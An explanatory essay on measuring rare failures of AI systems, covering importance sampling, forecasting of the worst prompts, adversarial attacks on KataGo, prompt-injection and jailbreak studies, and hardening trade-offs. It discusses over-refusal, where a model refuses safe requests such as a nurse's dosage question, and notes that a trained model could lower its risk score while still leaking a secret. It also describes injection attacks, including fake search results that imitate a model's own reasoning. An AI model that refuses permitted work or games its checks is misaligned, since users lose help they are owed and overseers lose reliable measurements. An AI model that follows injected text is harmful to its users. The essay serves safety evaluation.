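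Imagine a program with one serious bug that affects one run in 1,000 and 100 trivial bugs that each affect one run in a billion. Each debug test has a one-in-2,000 chance of triggering any given bug. After 1,000 tests, the debug testers will have found about 40 bugs on average and lowered the expected failure rate from 0.1% to 0.061%. The operational testers will have found only 0.63 bugs on average but lowered it to 0.037%.

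*Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984) found that many faults in real programs surface extremely rarely. A long list of fixed bugs is therefore weak evidence that users will have fewer problems.

Debug testing does better than operational testing when testers guess correctly where the serious bugs are. In one example from Frankl and colleagues, 400 debug tests leave an expected failure rate of 0.226%, compared with 0.250% for operational testing, even though the debug tests are slightly less likely to find at least one bug. But the debug tests concentrate on one serious bug and almost never trigger the 19 smaller ones, so operational testing does better after about 1,300 tests.

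An extremely reliable program almost never fails in ordinary runs, so the only practical way to find its remaining bugs is to search for failures deliberately. But that search can't show how reliable the program has become because, as Frankl and colleagues point out, the chance of triggering a failure during the search need not be related to the chance of a failure in ordinary use.

### Weighting each failure

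*Importance sampling* corrects the results of a search by weighting each failure. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in real use, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the search will pick it. The evaluator draws $n$ situations from $Q$, records $F(x)=1$ for each failure and 0 otherwise, and estimates the failure rate in real use as

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

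If the search picks a situation 50 times as often as real use would, each failure there counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose an assistant fails whenever someone books a trip across the international date line on a leap day. One request in a million is like this, but the evaluator makes them 1% of the test. In 10,000 tests, about 100 will fail. Each failure has a weight of one in a million divided by 1%, or 1/10,000, so the estimate is

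$$\frac{100\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The number of failures will typically vary by about 10 either way, so the estimate will usually be within 10% or 20% of the true rate. Getting the same precision by sampling ordinary requests would take about 100 million runs, enough to see 100 failures.

The calculation depends on $P$. If customers make such bookings ten times as often as the evaluator thinks, the estimate will be ten times too low, and running more tests won't fix the error. Nobody can apply the correction to AutoElicit's results because we don't know how often users write each of its requests.

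The estimate can also be wrong if the search misses some kind of failure. Suppose the assistant also fails on requests that mix two alphabets. These make up one request in 100,000, so the true failure rate is 11 in a million. If the search never picks them, the estimate will stay at one in a million, and the evaluator will have no sign that it is too low.

If the search picks these requests once in 10 million draws, about 99.9% of 10,000-test runs will include none of them, and the estimate will be 11 times too low. In the remaining runs, a single failure with a weight of 100 will push the estimate to about 1%, which is 900 times too high. The method is *unbiased*, meaning that the average over many repetitions would be right, but an evaluator who runs the test once will get a badly wrong answer.

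*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". One precaution is to draw some of the tests from $P$, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when it estimates error rates on benchmarks that models have almost solved. If half the draws come from $P$, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected failure distorts the estimate much less. But the evaluator still has to find the neglected failures, and there is only about a 5% chance that 5,000 ordinary requests would include one with mixed alphabets.

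### Robots and cars

Simulators make importance sampling much easier, because the researchers choose $P$ themselves. Uesato and colleagues used it to estimate how often their simulated car and humanoid failed, again using their failure predictor to help decide which starting conditions to run. In theory, it is best to run each condition drawn from $P$ with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of failure. A condition 100 times as likely to end in failure as another would then be ten times as likely to be run, and each failure there would count a tenth as much.

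Importance sampling needed 750 episodes to get within a factor of three of the car's true failure rate 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and ordinary sampling needed 510,000.

These savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings for finding a single failure. A search for one failure can keep trying the most dangerous known conditions, but an estimate of the failure rate has to include every common way of failing. The researchers checked their estimates against millions of ordinary episodes, so there is good evidence that the method missed little in these two simulators.

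Better estimates also helped them choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 versions, so it couldn't rank those. Importance sampling soon identified the weak versions, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing selected.

If the predictor underestimates the danger of some conditions, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the search and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it won't help with failures too rare for ordinary tests to find.

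In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues applied the same idea to traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, they trained simulated cars to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near a self-driving car, such as cutting in front of it. Most of the time, the surrounding cars drove normally, following a model based on records of real traffic. Training was difficult because few moments in a drive could lead to a crash, so the researchers removed the others, more than 99% of time steps, from the training data.

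Each hostile manoeuvre changes how much a crash counts. Suppose an ordinary driver would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the hostile traffic does so once in ten. A crash that follows one such manoeuvre counts as a thousandth of a crash, and a crash that took two counts as a millionth.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 310 hostile tests, compared with one in 6.3 million ordinary ones. Reporting the first figure as the car's accident rate would overstate it by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the hostile tests gave rates for each type of crash that agreed with those from 234 million ordinary simulations, within the precision of the test.

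The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate with a margin of error of 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
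| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car reacted to simulated traffic. The speed-ups there are very large, but they are harder to check than the ones from simulation, because it would be impractical to drive a real car through 21 million ordinary tests to see whether the estimate was right.

The researchers also found that one version of their training method produced traffic that gave too low an estimate of the crash rate. That version learned from crashes caused by its own changing behaviour, which skewed the training. They noticed the error by comparing the result with ordinary simulations, which isn't possible when failures are too rare or too expensive to observe.

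Even the successful version covers only what the simulator includes. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not, for example, the weather. If the car also crashes in thick fog, its accident rate on real roads will be higher than the estimate, however precise the estimate is.

### Sampling a model's replies

Both the question a user asks a chatbot and the reply the model generates depend on chance. We rarely know how likely a question is. But a language model calculates the probability of every word it might write next, so anyone with access to the model can calculate the probability of any reply to a given question.

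Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed request. They added a pattern to the model's internal activity that made harmful replies more likely, and collected replies from the altered model. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

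Many harmful replies are too rare for a normal test to catch. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. It gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Importance sampling produced similar estimates of how likely a harmful reply was, using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

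The method also works for accidents. Angell and colleagues tested two models on small sets of harmless but leading questions that could prompt a hallucination or flattery. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling with the same number of replies, and its advantage was greatest when the failure was rare.

But those questions were more likely than usual to cause trouble. Each result is the chance that the model will answer one particular question badly. To work out its overall hallucination rate, a company would also need to know how often customers ask such questions. Angell and colleagues say that building a realistic model of users' questions would be an extremely valuable next step.

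Small differences in wording make accident rates harder to estimate. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If harmless questions are equally sensitive, an evaluator would need to know how often people use each wording, not just how often they ask about each topic.

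Importance sampling also depends on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, present a method that doesn't need an altered model. It starts many replies with the original model, then uses more computation to continue the beginnings that seem most likely to end in a failure. If it continues one beginning five times, each continuation counts for a fifth as much. They found this more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling, but it can waste computation if the early signs of failure are misleading.

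### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Another way to estimate rare failures is to extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict how bad the worst of 90,000 prompts would be after testing only a few hundred.

They begin by measuring each prompt's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even if a prompt has never caused a failure, a probability of 1% is more worrying than one of 0.001%. They convert each probability to a score,

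$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. A branch of statistics called *extreme value theory*, which people also use to forecast floods, suggests that under certain conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, then

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed is then

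$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the pattern continues, it will fall by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

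In their main test, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and generated 100,000 prompts for each, meant to get instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were very far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250.

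The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A safety team would probably prefer a method that errs towards caution, but the forecast would still be too optimistic about one time in three.

Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword. The average error was much lower, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

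Another test was closer to accidents. The researchers wrote 100,000 ordinary job descriptions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked whether any of them would lead it to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. A forecast would be most useful when no job description in the initial test had raised the probability above 50%, but in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

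Jones and colleagues contrast their method, extrapolation, with a direct search, which may find failures too rare to matter or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Extrapolation avoids both problems if the test prompts come from the same mix as prompts in real use. They didn't test what happens when that mix changes, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts.

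Angell and colleagues combined the two methods, using importance sampling to measure the risk of each request and extreme value theory to predict the risk of new ones. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers had randomly divided 25 rewordings of each request between the test and the forecast. Most of the "new" requests were therefore rewordings of ones they had already measured, whereas a company's customers may ask about something else.

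Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, estimating the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

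They trace the error to three causes. Random variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the scores don't follow a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. And if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, the forecast tends to be too low, possibly by a lot.

They demonstrated the last problem with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The model's responses to ordinary prompts revealed little about how it would respond to the strong ones, so a test without strong attacks lacked information that no formula could recover.

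Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the formula. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, made a forecast from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

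This could help a developer who needs many forecasts from small tests, but the developer must already have examples of the rare prompts to train on. The model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score measured only the first word of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later in the reply. The researchers found no leaks in thousands of longer replies after training, but a developer who uses this method would need a similar check that isn't part of the training.

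## Does a successful attack predict accidents, and can fixing it cause new ones?

Often an operator has only one successful attack to go on, which is too little to weight or extrapolate from. The attack proves that the system can fail, but ordinary use might trigger that failure every hour or never. The board game Go is a good test because an attacker playing against a Go program can only make legal moves, so everything the attacker does could also happen in an honest game.

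### A program that loses to a bad player

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and with 4,096 steps of search it plays much better than any human. At that setting, the attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It could look up what KataGo's neural network would play in any position, but had no access to the network's inner workings. Even with 10 million steps of search, which take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

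The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

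In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimates that such rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Even when a ring does arise, KataGo might handle it correctly or win anyway. Using the attacker's win rate as an accident rate would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of nearly 1,000 or more.

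The weakness probably survived training because it rarely comes up. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so training tends to remove mistakes that often make it lose. Wu also suspects that the type of network contributes. A group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it, and he thinks the network counts these points by passing running totals from stone to stone. That works for a group that branches like a tree, but if the group forms a ring, the network may count the same points repeatedly.

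Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a different type of network, which doesn't have to pass information between neighbouring points. An attacker still beat it in 78% of games by capturing rings. A likely remaining cause is that the program had too little practice with rings. If so, the same should apply to other systems. Training a system more thoroughly on ordinary use should make its remaining failures rarer in ordinary use, so an attack that finds one will reveal less about accidents.

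Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. It may still have caused accidents. If KataGo misjudged a ring while analysing someone's game, the player would probably have trusted the program.

### When an attack does predict accidents

Even at a rate of one game in 1,000, dangerous rings could be common on a popular service. If people played a million games a day against KataGo, up to 1,000 could contain one. Losing a game of Go hurts nobody, but a pharmacy would not accept the same error rate in its prescriptions.

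A failure may also be common if a simple search finds it quickly. If a tester draws ordinary requests at random and the 100th is the first to fail, the failure rate is probably between one in 4,000 and one in 27, at 95% confidence. This estimate works only because nobody steered the search toward failures. The search that beat KataGo was steered, and training the attacker took the equivalent of one graphics chip running for 2,223 days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. People could easily repeat the attack once they knew it, but that didn't make rings any more common in games where nobody was attempting it.

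To judge whether an attack predicts accidents, it helps to ask whether an honest person might have sent the same thing. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to find prompt injections. In one attack, it wrote a fake search result that imitated the target model's private reasoning, and the target followed the instructions in it as if it had written them itself. A web page written in good faith is very unlikely to contain such text.

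In another attack from the same research, the attacker simply asked the target to reply in Chinese. The target had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attack succeeded. Any Chinese-speaking customer could make the same request, so the attack predicts an accident by the grader's standard. But someone who wrote that rule for a real product would probably have meant to ban things like smiley faces, and the customer would be happy with the answer.

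### More tries and different instructions

A large number of users can, in effect, make repeated attempts as a persistent attacker does. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made many independent attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before making the next. Both succeeded on more tasks as the number of attempts rose, but the one that saw its results did better, especially after many attempts. Honest users don't adjust their requests to cause a failure, so the independent attempts are the better guide to accidents, although they were still written as attacks.

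Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given task. The share of tasks on which at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$A(N)=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big],$$

where the average is over tasks. For instance, if $p$ is 5% for one task in ten and zero for the rest, a single attempt succeeds on 0.5% of tasks and 100 attempts succeed on 9.9%. The first figure is the one that matters for predicting how often people who ask once will have a problem. The second tells the developer how many tasks need fixing.

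How often attacks succeed can also change a lot while failures without an attack stay the same. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent identical attacks to seven open models and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Each of five prompts described a personality, such as a conscientious one, and none was related to safety.

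The conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. An attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 54% of the time with no personality and 2% of the time with one of the five personalities. But when the researchers sent the harmful requests without an attack, no model complied under any of the prompts.

This is good evidence against treating a jailbreak score as a general measure of how easily a model goes wrong. The score didn't even predict how often these models would comply with the same harmful requests in plain language. But deliberate harmful requests aren't accidents, and a result of 0% doesn't rule out rare failures.

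The personalities had no consistent effect either. The conscientious personality raised the success rate of one other attack on Llama-2-7B by only 4 points and left that of another unchanged. But for 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it was without one. An operator who tests a model and then gives it a friendlier manner should therefore test it again.

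### Fixing a Go program

Wang and colleagues first attacked KataGo in a different way, by getting it to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The rule seems to have made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. The new version won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without the rule when playing without search, and 461 of 1,000 with search. Winning only 917 of 2,000 games would be very unlikely if the two were exactly equal, though Wang and colleagues' description of them as about equally strong is fair for most purposes.

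The ring attack was harder to fix. Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack is already under way. The original attacker soon won hardly any games. But each time researchers trained a new attacker against the improved program, it learned to win. Tseng and colleagues also tried alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. The table shows how often new attackers beat the hardened programs.

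| Hardened program | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% result came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Nothing in the results suggests that the hardening caused this weakness, which may have been there all along. The other attacks in the table all used rings whose differences in shape a human player would find trivial.

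These win rates make the fixes look worse than they probably are for honest players. Within two months of the change, Wu reported that KataGo's judgement had shifted dramatically in many positions with rings and was still improving. KataGo therefore probably plays better than before when a ring comes up by chance. A fix can prevent most accidents and still fail against the next attacker, because the accident rate depends on all the rings that come up by chance, while an attacker needs only one kind that the program still misjudges.

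Hardening a system also leaves less of its training for ordinary situations. Wu kept the share of attack positions small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. Tseng and colleagues had KataGo play against the attacker in 18% of its training games, and were willing to accept some loss of strength in normal games.

### Refusing too much

A language model can resist many attacks just by refusing more often. It may then also refuse safe requests, which developers call *over-refusal*. For example, a nurse might ask how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and the model might reply that it can't discuss overdoses. This is an accidental failure, since nobody wanted the nurse to go without an answer.

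Safe requests are usually far more common than malicious ones, so even a small rise in over-refusal affects many people. For example, a service might get a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Suppose that before hardening, its model complies with 5% of the malicious requests and refuses 1% of the safe ones, and that after hardening, it complies with 1% of the malicious requests and refuses 2% of the safe ones. The service now gives four fewer harmful replies a day but refuses about 10,000 more safe requests. That may be worth it if the harmful replies could help someone make a weapon, but not if they merely contain swear words.

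A test made up only of attacks can't detect over-refusal, which is the refusal of safe requests. Franco's jailbreak tests, for example, recorded how often Fable 5 gave no reply, but every request had a harmful aim, so that figure isn't an over-refusal rate. Evaluators need a separate set of safe requests, preferably ones that sound dangerous. OpenAI ran separate over-refusal tests when it assessed how well GPT-5.6 withstands attack.

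Training a model against a badly defined failure could make over-refusal worse. For example, a model trained to resist the "attack" that asked for a reply in Chinese might learn to turn away Chinese speakers, which would improve its attack score by making it less useful.

### More truthful and less safe

Making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small addition to Llama-3-8B that made it more likely to give wrong answers, then reversed the addition's effect to make its answers more accurate. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA and counted unsafe replies to two lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

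| Strength of the push towards truth | Right on TruthfulQA | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A mild push had little effect, good or bad. The strongest push nearly doubled the number of right answers, but the model still got about three-quarters of the questions wrong and lost most of its resistance to harmful requests. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also led to more unsafe replies.

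To find out why, the researchers switched off the model's *attention heads* one at a time. Attention heads move information from one part of the text to another. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, so weakening them affected both. When the researchers overrode the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model complied with many more harmful requests.

The strongest pushes may also have damaged the model more generally. One of its unsafe replies begins with the garbled phrase "I'm't excited to talk about a virus". Pushing the model equally hard in a random direction would help show how much of the effect has to do with truth.

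A model that answers more freely isn't always more truthful either. The researchers' example of the truthful version is an answer that gives crime rates for six groups of people. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which strongly suggests that the model made them up.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that turning down certain neurons linked to false answers generally made models less likely to comply with jailbreaks. The two methods may work differently. Turning down those neurons makes a model less inclined to satisfy the user, which should reduce both guessing and harmful compliance. The push towards truth seems to have made the model more forthcoming, which is useful when it has the right answer but harmful when it should refuse. Both experiments suggest that hallucination and refusal share some internal mechanisms, but a developer can't assume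 that fixing one will improve or worsen the other.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the damage when training a model on new tasks. They identified the patterns of activity involved in refusals and separated them from those involved in hallucination. If $g$ is the change that a training step would make, and $\Pi(g)$ is the part of it that would affect refusals, they applied only the rest:

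$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi(g).$$

They tried this while training two models on common-sense questions. Without the protection, training raised Llama-3-8B's average score on seven tests from 67.2% to 76.4%, but it also raised the share of unsafe replies on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%. With the protection, the model scored 75.1%, and 0.6% of its AdvBench replies were unsafe. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.0% with the protection and 76.1% without it, and the protected model gave no unsafe replies on AdvBench.

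Both models were also more truthful with the protection. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which gives higher scores than the earlier test, Llama started at 34.8% and scored 33.2% after ordinary training and 36.5% after protected training. Qwen started at 47.3% and scored 43.8% after ordinary training and 49.3% after protected training. The differences are small, but they suggest that developers don't have to choose between truthful answers and firm refusals.

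### Hardening without much harm

Adversarial training made image classifiers worse in fog, but some other attempts at hardening have done little or no harm to ordinary performance. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues trained a text classifier against attackers without making it worse on ordinary text. The classifier could still be attacked successfully, though, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) cites the work as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of such training.

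OpenAI has since done something similar on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model alongside several defending models, then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything.

In an exercise set aside from training, the attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6. The model also resisted 95.9% of the attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Part of this improvement may come from GPT-5.6 being a newer, more capable model. It resisted only between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on some kinds of attack and task that the researchers had kept out of its training.

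Rewarding the defender for finishing the task is a sensible precaution against over-refusal, but it doesn't cover every ordinary task. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual, the agent has to follow instructions in a document. Hardening might make a model less likely to follow any such instructions, so that it skips a step or declines the job. A developer could test for this by comparing the same model with and without the extra training on tasks that contain honest instructions and no attacks.
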